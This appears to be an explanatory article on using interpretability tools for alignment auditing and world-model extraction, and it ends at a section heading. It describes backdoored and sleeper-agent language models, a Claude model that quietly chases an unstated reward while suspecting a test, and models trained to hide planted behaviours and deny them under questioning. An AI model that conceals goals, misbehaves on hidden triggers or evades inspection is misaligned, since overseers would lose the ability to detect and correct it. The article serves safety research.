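# Using interpretability research to test AI alignment and to extract world models from neural networks

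## What is interpretability research, and what could its findings be used for?

Interpretability research is the study of how neural networks work internally, in terms people can understand. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The weights are set by a training process, not chosen by engineers, and this process adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit the training data. As a result, even the people who built a network usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Many tests of AI systems use black-box methods, which examine only inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers use white-box methods, which also examine the internals.

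Interpretability findings could have two practical uses. Testers could use them to find conditions under which a seemingly well-behaved model misbehaves. People could also use them to extract what a network has learned about the world, either to check it or to learn from it. Both uses depend on the same few tools.

### Activations, layers and features

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a token's list, using information from that list and the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given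 layer for a given input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which also carries information that is hard to decode.

An activation is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and much of the field is based on the idea that directions in this space have meanings. Moving an activation in one direction might make the text more likely to continue in French, and moving it in another might make the next line of a poem end in "-ight". Researchers call a property that a network represents as a direction a "feature".

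A space with 5,000 dimensions has only 5,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores the extra features in overlapping directions. Suppose an activation is the sum x = Σ aᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the direction of feature i (with length one) and aᵢ is its strength. Measuring feature j by projecting x onto fⱼ gives aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ), where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum, called interference, stays small as long as few features are active at once and their directions overlap only slightly.

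Superposition would also explain why a single neuron, one of the network's computing units, can seem to do several unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata disputed this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blaming the apparent mix of jobs in an early image model's neurons on faults in its architecture and on weak tools. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures shift with the threshold for what counts as one job. If they hold up, researchers could often study neurons directly, with less need for tools that first separate a network into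 features.

### Four tools and one couplet

Given the prompt "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku can finish with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model writes one token at a time. It might select "rabbit" only at the end of the second line, or it might already have selected the word at the line break and then write the line to lead up to it. The finished poem looks the same either way, so the couplet is a convenient test for tools that examine the model's internal computation.

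A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. For the carrot couplet, it would use the activation at the line break to predict the word that will end the next line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained such probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. Their probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adds a constant b, and converts Wh + b into a probability for each word. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. It did far better on couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the signal at the line break grew with model size in all three model families they tested.

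A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activation while it is running to change its behaviour, whereas a probe only reads activations. Researchers can build a steering vector from two sets of examples. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) took the average activation near the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token pushes the second line towards the "pain" rhyme. In another of their examples, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which changed the middle of the line as well as its last word.

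Unlike these two tools, a sparse autoencoder does not require a researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network that represents an activation as a short list of active features and their strengths, drawn from many possible features, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using too many features. A person or another model must then work out what each feature means by looking at the texts that activate it.

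Researchers can also strengthen or weaken features. As Maar and colleagues recount, an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, on the carrot couplet in 2025. The team found components at the line break that seemed to represent "rabbit". When it suppressed them, the model wrote other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. When it injected a direction for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which does not rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar experiment on the Qwen-3 family, in which multiplying the features for a new rhyme by seven changed the rhyme in the larger models, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set by training).

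An activation-to-text tool is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. One version, introduced in *Activation Oracles* (2025), takes an activation and a question in plain language and returns an answer. A tester could give it the activation at the line break and ask which word will end the poem. Another version, the natural language autoencoder, takes no question and returns a few paragraphs of description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two models, one that turns an activation h into a text z and one that turns z back into an activation ĥ. The researchers trained the pair to make the squared distance between h and ĥ small, so the text has to carry information about the activation. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80% of the variation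 in activations through text alone.

When the newer model Claude Opus 4.6 completed the carrot couplet, the description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. Steered this way, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd.

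These tools are the easiest to use and to over-trust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is reading. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Oracles, by contrast, can give answers that are too generic to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers had this problem.

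### Why reading an activation is weaker evidence than changing it

A probe that predicts the rhyme from the activation at the line break shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, makes the same point about probes in general, which find correlations. In the couplet, the model might copy the sound of "grab it" into the activation at the line break just because each token collects information from earlier ones, and then never use that copy.

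A causal intervention can test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads from it. The researcher changes the internal representation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Ma and Rui used one such method, activation patching. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes, copied the activation at one layer and one token from the second run into the first, and counted how often the poem then took the second rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the second rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although probes could read the coming rhyme there in all three models. Those two models used the activation at the rhyme word instead, and patching that word did change the poem. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with an interval of 48 to 78%, but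 the difference between the models is much larger than that uncertainty.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui also found the parts responsible. Attention heads are the components of a layer that move information from one token to another. In a test that isolated the path from the rhyme word, they replaced the outputs of just five heads at the line break, and the model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. This was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

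Researchers can still disagree about what an intervention shows. Maar and colleagues conclude that models with as few as one billion parameters plan their rhymes, partly because steering at the last word of the first line changes the rhyme of the second. But that steering would also affect a model that only looked back at the end of the first line, "grab it", when it needed a rhyme. Their better evidence is that the words in the middle of the second line also lead towards the rhyme. They removed the first line, asked each model to fill in the last word of the second, and got the intended rhyme more often than chance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* casts doubt on this for the Qwen-3 models, where steering changed the middle of the line but the changed words did little to make the new rhyme more likely. All of these experiments show that something near the end of the first line influences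 the rhyme. Whether it counts as a plan depends on where it is and what else it affects.

### Two uses for a finding

The first use is adversarial alignment testing, the deliberate search for inputs, situations or internal states in which a seemingly aligned model misbehaves. Testers can use findings about a model's internals to decide what to test. If a tool suggests that a model keeps track of what its grader rewards, a tester can set up a task in which the reward and the user's instructions conflict, and see which the model follows. The tester then judges the model by its behaviour rather than by the tool's output. A tool that is often wrong can therefore still be useful, since a false finding wastes only the time it takes to check, but a tool finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

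In the second use, the extracted world model is itself the product. A world model is an internal representation of an environment's states and how they change, which the network uses to predict or act. For example, networks trained on moves in the board game Othello develop a representation of the board. People who extract a world model want to describe the network accurately, and often the world too. Unlike a finding about alignment, this description can't be confirmed by observing misbehaviour, so it needs other checks, and omissions may do as much harm as errors.

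The two uses overlap when a network models its own situation. A language model's picture of the world can include who is asking, what earns a reward and whether the conversation is a test. The model's "beliefs" about such things are shorthand for internal representations that affect what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in its instructions gave a reward for even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the tool's descriptions, along with a suspicion that this might be an alignment test.

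The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the resulting difference at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence than the couplet experiment, where the edit contained the word "mouse" and the steering might simply have promoted that word. Here the edit changed what a number would earn but added nothing about which number to write.

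A tester can also ask about such a belief directly. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers gave an activation oracle activations from three depths of a model and asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They asked with the two options in both orders because an oracle may favour the last one. The answer describes one part of the model's world model and is also evidence about whether good behaviour in the test would continue outside it.

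### Hostile inputs and hidden aims

Researchers use "adversarial" for two different worries about alignment. One is that a model may not stay helpful and harmless when a hostile user gives it the worst input they can find. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, counting an attack as successful if it made the model output a chosen toxic word. The stronger of their two automated attacks could alter up to 30 tokens. When those tokens came after the question, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no alignment training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chatbot with alignment training.

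The low figure for Vicuna may only reflect a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues tested automated attacks on cases where they knew, from a brute-force search, that a successful input existed, and the attacks still failed to find it. With models that accept images, the researchers could easily induce harmful text by making small changes to a picture.

Tests for hidden bad aims look for a goal that the developers did not intend, in a model that behaves well for as long as it expects misbehaviour to be caught or corrected. The misbehaviour needs no hostile user, and something as ordinary as a sign that nobody is watching could set it off. A model that resists every strange string of tokens might still have such a goal, and one that is easy to trick into swearing might have none. Knowledge of the internals can help in both kinds of test, but it adds more to the search for hidden aims, because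 a model that conceals a goal would also be expected to behave well when tested. As with attacks, a search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a problem that was there.

### Where the two proposals came from

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes both uses. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, put auditing first: developers would examine what a system had learned before deploying it, and if they found something dangerous, they could throw it out and try again. He called this second try a "mulligan", a term from golf. To measure progress, the team used an auditing game in which one researcher tampered with a network and another had to work out the change from the internals alone. For instance, the network might be altered to label pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Hubinger added that a second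 try helps most when the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools.

Olah also hoped that better tools would let engineers design networks deliberately and let trainers give feedback on how a model reached its answer. Hubinger linked this kind of feedback to relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer searches for descriptions of situations that would make a model misbehave. The fourth route was microscope AI, the proposal to train a network and learn from its internals instead of letting it act. Olah thought that such systems would probably not be competitive with ones that act, and was mostly betting on the other routes.

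Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments of this kind in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* in 2022, crediting Hubinger's post for several of them. The list separates a full audit from auditing for deception, which Nanda considered much less demanding because inspecting random parts of a model might be enough. A small discussion group rated general help for alignment research highest, followed by the two kinds of auditing, with microscope AI near the bottom. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously.

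Members of that group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda favoured auditing a finished model. He doubted that the tools would keep working if they were used during training, because training would push the model towards whatever fooled them. Others thought it was better to use the tools early and steer training away from deceptive models altogether, because a sophisticated deceiver might learn to avoid incriminating thoughts under inspection. *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* later criticised most of the list, including auditing for deception, though Nanda largely sided with the people who replied to it.

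By 2025 the two proposals had become part of the field's common agenda. The survey by Sharkey and colleagues, a group of researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, lists as goals both microscope AI and the use of model internals in evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail).

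## How can knowledge of a model's internals guide the search for its failures?

Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million. A tester who tries 100,000 random inputs will see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 9.5%. Raising that to 95% would take about three million inputs. After release, a billion requests would trigger the failure about a thousand times.

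A clean test record is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger assumes that every use of a model carries the same unknown chance of failure, and that all values of that chance are equally likely before testing. After n tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). With 100,000 clean tests and a million later uses, this is about 91%. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since real failures may well be less likely. But the formula also assumes that later uses resemble the tests, which is too optimistic if the model can tell the two apart.

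To study rare failures, researchers often plant one in a model, such as a backdoor (or trojan), which is a behaviour trained to appear when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without a prompt, in case it repeated some of the data used to plant the backdoor, and only one text came close to the subject. When they scored all 512 using the model's activations, that text ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The Harry Potter text was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have set off the backdoor, so a tester would still have had to try variations on it. But trying variations on a few high-scoring texts is much less work than reading all 512.

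A tester may not need the exact trigger either, because some backdoors respond to more than one string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers from backdoored language models. Moving the trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference.

Knowledge of a model's internals can narrow the search for its failures. Testers can use a finding about the internals to write an input and try it on the model. If they can't write the right input, they can change the model's activations directly and see how it behaves.

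### Turning a finding into a test input

An adversarial example for an image classifier is usually a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels. The changes look like noise to a person, so a successful attack shows that the network can be fooled but reveals little about what it has learned. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks that people could describe in words. They attacked ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset.

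They used a second network that generates images, and they altered its activations instead of altering pixels. A change to a generator's activations tends to produce shapes and objects. The generator made a small patch, which they pasted into a photograph before running the classifier. They then adjusted the change, δ, to minimise

E[L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y)] + R.

Here A is the photograph x with the patch pasted in at location l after a random transformation t, C is the classifier, y is the wrong category that the attack is meant to produce, and L is small when the classifier outputs y. R penalises noisy patterns. The average runs over many photographs, transformations and locations, so the patch cannot depend on the quirks of one photograph.

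The patches meant to make the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network treats a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. To check, the researchers chose a real object with similar features, a traffic light, and pasted it into a photograph of a bee. The network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. The check matters because the patches might have worked through a hidden pattern in their pixels, which an ordinary picture of a traffic light would be unlikely to share.

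The patches also worked when printed. The team made 100, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong category was 31%, although it varied widely. By comparison, pasting in a real picture of the wrong category gave an average confidence of only 0.24% in the digital tests. There is less evidence that people can use a patch to work out which real objects will fool the classifier. For nearly every attack the researchers tried ten natural pictures, and they displayed the six most successful results out of 50 photographs. They describe this part as a proof of concept. It shows that a person can identify a weakness by studying a patch, but not how often such guesses are right.

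Stephen Casper, the first author, has argued from work like this that interpretability tools and adversarial examples do similar jobs. An adversarial example that people can describe reveals an association that the network has learned. An attack is also a good test of an interpretation. Casper and colleagues point out that it is easy to come up with an interpretation and harder to show that it is useful. If an interpretation lets someone predict which real objects will fool a network, it has passed a test that a merely plausible one would probably fail. The argument is especially strong for hidden aims, since the inputs that reveal such an aim may be very hard to find, while the machinery behind it must be somewhere in the network. It is weaker for pixel-level attacks, which can succeed without anyone learning anything from them. Knowledge of a model's internals can also help attackers.

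### How often do people find a planted trigger?

A few examples do not show whether a tool is reliable. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test with known answers by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet50. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label any picture a "bullfrog". Four responded to a visual style, such as wood grain or jaguar fur, applied to the whole picture. The other four responded to an object naturally in the scene, so that the network labeled a photograph containing a fork a "cicada". The researchers planted each trojan by changing between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 of the training images. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

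Saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a decision, did poorly. The researchers gave 16 of them images that contained a patch trigger and measured how well the highlighted region matched the patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. In practice, a tester would also have to find an image containing the trigger before using these tools.

Feature synthesis tools do not need one, because they build an image from scratch that pushes the network towards a chosen output. The team tested nine, including the 2021 patch method and two new versions of it. One of the new versions automates the step from the coloured circles to the traffic light. It uses the target network's activations to find the pictures in a large natural set that are most similar to the synthetic patches, then tests which of them fool the classifier.

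For each tool, 100 people looked at the ten best images for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools were the patch methods and one that visualises the output neuron for the wrong category, but even with these, people chose the right trigger no more than half the time. No tool was generally successful on the style trojans. A group of 100 people who saw the images from all nine tools did best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. Images of individual neurons deep inside the network helped less than images of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, many of which also respond to irrelevant things.

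These rates are probably higher than the same tools would achieve in a real audit. The researchers aimed the tools at the category they had chosen for the trojan, and the correct trigger was always among the eight options. An auditor of a real model would have neither the category nor a list of options. Planted trojans are also easier to find than natural flaws because they tend to create unusually strong associations. On the other hand, the tools are several years old, and the test covers only image classifiers. Auditing games with language models, in which investigators have to search freely, are a harder test of newer tools.

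In language models, a tool that recognises a trigger may still reveal little about what the trigger does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoder features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the output language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch to French or German. Some features could cause the switch without any trigger, so a tester who found one could have seen the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger.

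### Situations that nobody can write down

Some failures may depend on inputs that no tester could produce. In an example Hubinger takes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, a deceptive model could behave well until its input contained the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Nobody had found these factors when Hubinger was writing, so testers could not supply them. But somebody might publish them after the model's release, and the model could easily check them by multiplying. Any condition that is easier to check than to produce would work the same way. A more ordinary signal is the date, which a model might infer from the web text it reads.

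Christiano's answer, relaxed adversarial training, makes the tester's task easier. The tester, who may be another AI system, only has to describe an input that would make the model misbehave, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce it. Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input and sets two conditions. It should still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if a model would behave unacceptably on one, the tester should be able to find it easily. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing interesting. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

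*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns this into a quantity that training could reduce. If α is a description, then

P(failure after release) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(failure | α),

where P(α) is the chance that a real input fits the description. Suppose that the factors of RSA-2048 have a 1% chance of turning up in the model's input, and that the model would misbehave 90% of the time if they did. The product is 0.9%, and training would penalise the model accordingly. This also deals with the absurd descriptions. If a model is safe, inputs that would make it want to kill everyone are extremely unlikely, so they add almost nothing to the penalty.

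The second factor is hard to estimate. Nobody can make inputs that contain the factors, so nobody can measure how often the model fails on them. An overseer has to work it out from the model's internals, which is why Hubinger calls transparency the core problem. The overseer would need to know what the model's picture of the world contains, which conditions affect its decisions most, what it would do in situations the overseer cannot create, and what goal it is pursuing, if any.

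Hubinger's overseer is uncertain by default, so a model that nobody can understand does not pass. This makes the overseer harder to fool, but the method works only if a capable model exists whose safety the overseer can verify, and if training can find that model without many extra resources. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. Today's activation-to-text tools can address the kind of questions the overseer would ask, but their errors would be a serious problem for a method that relies on the answers for a guarantee.

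### Training against perturbed activations

In latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the model's activations instead of describing an input. If an activation in the middle of the network indicates that the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, an adversary could set that activation without knowing the factors. The developer can then train the model to behave well even when that activation is set.

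Write the network as g(f(x)), where f computes the activations at some hidden layer from the input x, and g computes the output from those activations. The training objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the desired output, and L measures how far the actual output is from y. The perturbation δ can be any change to the activations of length at most ε. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that δ changes the input.

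Training alternates between the two parts of this formula. With the weights fixed, the algorithm finds the small change to δ that would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, and shortens δ if its length exceeds ε. After several steps, it keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 steps for each perturbation and limited its length to 6. It perturbed four places in the network, from the first layer of token representations to layer 24, and repeated the whole process for 500 training steps.

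The method requires access to the model's internals but not an understanding of them. It borrows from interpretability the idea that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than raw inputs do. If this is right, a short search over activations can find failures that a very long search over texts would miss.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this on three networks. They planted eight trojans in each and then trained it further on data without triggers. They compared latent perturbations with input perturbations and with random changes to the hidden layer. For text, where tokens cannot change by small amounts, they applied the input perturbations to the first layer of token representations. Every method can trade some ordinary accuracy for robustness, so they measured the area under the curve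 of the best trade-offs each one reached.

In an image classifier, latent training improved this area by 68% more than input training did, both for 18 kinds of attack that were new to the network and for trojans with a patch trigger. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural objects, and about 1% in a text classifier that looked for descriptions of injuries. In the chatbot Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training removed trojans better with one training dataset, while input training removed the same trojans better with the other. In some settings, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched. Casper and colleagues also found that latent training was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way of choosing ε.

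### Aiming at a known kind of misbehaviour

The adversary in those experiments was optimized only to push the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a specific target in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each prompt came with a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The adversary searched for the perturbation δ that made ỹ most likely, and the model was then trained to give y despite δ.

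They applied this to Llama-3-8B-instruct, together with ordinary refusal training and perturbations of the token representations. The table gives the share of attacks that an automatic grader counted as successful.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
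| Answer already begun for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so the table does not isolate the effect of the latent one. A separate experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat compared the two, and adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness. That version also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, a strong defence that trains on automatically generated attack strings. The researchers still got past the Llama-3 version with a handwritten request disguised as a question about school history.

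Their backdoor experiment is closer to the search for hidden aims. They took five language models with planted keywords that switched off the models' safe behaviour, and tried to remove the backdoors without using the keywords. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. In one model, answers to prompts with the keyword scored −10.1 at first. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, raised this to −4.3, and adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.5. In the least successful case among the four with complete scores, ordinary training raised the score from −4.6 to −4.3, and adding perturbations raised it to 0.0. Ordinary training made one of the five backdoors stronger.

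Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the "sleeper agent" problem, named after a 2024 study by Hubinger and others. That study found that training on adversarial inputs could strengthen a backdoor triggered when a prompt indicated a certain year. The result from Sheshadri's team is impressive for backdoors with an unknown trigger, but the team knew roughly what the bad behaviour was and used examples of harmful text to target the perturbations. Someone looking for a goal that the developers never imagined would have no such examples. The untargeted method does not need them, but in the team's comparison it did about as well as the targeted method against some attacks and much worse against others.

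It is also unclear whether the training removes a bad behaviour or only hides it more deeply. In another experiment, the team trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on two examples from the forgotten material. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance in models trained without latent perturbations and 60% in models trained with them, so much of the knowledge was evidently still there in both cases.

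Some later work reduces the computation the method needs or changes its target. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better trade-off between robustness and computation. It updates the model through a small set of extra weights and guides the attack using findings about the model's circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) targets character instead of particular harmful outputs. The perturbations push the model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, taken from a public collection of personality questions, and training teaches it to disagree. If such training carried over to behaviour in general, developers would not need to foresee each kind of misbehaviour, though they would still have to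 choose the traits.

### Can a perturbed state arise from a real input?

The perturbed activations used in latent adversarial training may never occur in practice. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce every internal state, and they see this as part of the method's appeal because it lets the search go beyond the inputs that developers can think of. But a model might then misbehave under a perturbation for reasons unrelated to how it will behave on real inputs.

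*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) supports the objection with experiments on steering vectors, another kind of perturbation. The researchers tried to work backwards from steered activations to a prompt that would produce them. In one example with a steering vector for refusal, the recovered prompt matched the original request for a hacking program except for a special token at the end, and the model still refused it. They conclude that no prompt produces the steered activations.

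But an exact match is a very strict standard. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, and each produces one set of activations, whereas activations could in principle vary continuously. Almost any nudge, even one far too small to matter, will therefore move the activations to a point that no prompt produces. For safety, it matters more whether some real input produces a state close enough to have the same effect, and failing to find an exact match does not rule that out.

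Defenders of the method can reply that it is safe to make a model robust to internal states that no real input can produce. Let R be the set of internal states that real inputs can produce, and let S be the set of states covered in training. If S contains all of R, the worst loss over S is at least as large as the worst loss over R, so a model that behaves well everywhere in S will behave well on every real input. Training on the impossible states in S only wastes some effort.

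This reasoning is sound, but its condition may not hold. S consists of states within a distance ε of the activations from ordinary training prompts, and a trigger could move the activations further than ε or in a direction that the search misses. A larger ε covers more states but makes the task harder, and an adversary can force any model to output any word with a large enough perturbation near the last layer. Casper and colleagues limited this problem by keeping all perturbed activations between the lowest and highest values that any neuron took on the current batch of real examples. That rules out the most extreme states, but a neuron can still take a value that is abnormal for it, and values that are each normal can still form a combination that never occurs.

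So the case for the method has to rest on experiments. The backdoor results are good evidence for it, because training on artificial states changed how the models responded to real keywords that they did not see during that training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) adds broader evidence from attacks on models that had gone through safety training or unlearning. Some attacks used the input, and others changed weights or activations. The success of some of these internal attacks correlated with the success of input attacks held back for comparison. This correlation across models suggests that internal attacks measure something about real vulnerability, though it does not show that any particular perturbed state has a matching input. The trojans that became more entrenched are evidence against the method, since they show that robustness to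 the chosen perturbations can come with a worse response to a real trigger.

The training by Sheshadri and colleagues also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left the score unchanged. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score for conversation fell by about one point out of 100. Many developers would accept these losses for a chatbot that faces frequent attacks. All of the team's models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the losses could be different for a much larger model.

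A perturbation can also be used as a test without retraining the model. The objection then matters more, because the tester wants to know whether this model has a flaw, and almost any model will misbehave if perturbed strongly enough. The size of the perturbation needed can help answer that question. To find a backdoor in a classifier, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) computes, for each category, the smallest change to the activations that makes the model assign clean inputs to that category. A category whose result stands out is probably the backdoor's target. The method assumes there is only one such category.

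Language models have no short list of outputs to compare in this way, but a tester can check whether a small push in a meaningful direction has more effect than a random push of the same length. Researchers who steer models to act as if nobody were testing them need the same comparison. If the meaningful push produces misbehaviour, the tester has a good reason to look for a real situation that has the same effect. Finding one would answer the objection for that model.

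## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden goals planted in a model?

Auditing games measure how likely investigators are to find a flaw planted in a model. Researchers plant the flaw, then ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count successes. They can also give some investigators a tool and measure its uplift, which is how much better investigators do with it than without it. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

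Olah's team played an early version of this auditing game with image classifiers. A chatbot is harder to audit because it can generate answers that deny the flaw.

### Planting a flaw and training the model to deny it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models built for auditing games. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others depend on the situation. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

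The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Chat-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. These documents described the behaviour without demonstrating it, but training on them was enough to produce it.

At this stage many of the models confessed when asked, which would make auditing them too easy. So the team used another model to draw out confessions with direct questions, role play and tricks, and then had a model rewrite them without the admission. Weak denial training trained the target to give the rewritten answers. Strong denial training also trained it to avoid the original confessions. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two strengths of denial training gave 56 models. After denial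 training, every one still showed its behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did.

The investigator in AuditBench is also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent. It can always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most runs it has one further tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a separate model judges whether any of them is right. The team tested 13 tool configurations, counting chat alone, and ran each one 16 times on every target, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. Human investigators could not repeat the test this way, because someone who has learned a target's hidden behaviour cannot be tested on that target again.

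All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an agent finds a flaw but not how often it would report one in a model that has none.

### Four human teams and a fake Oxford study

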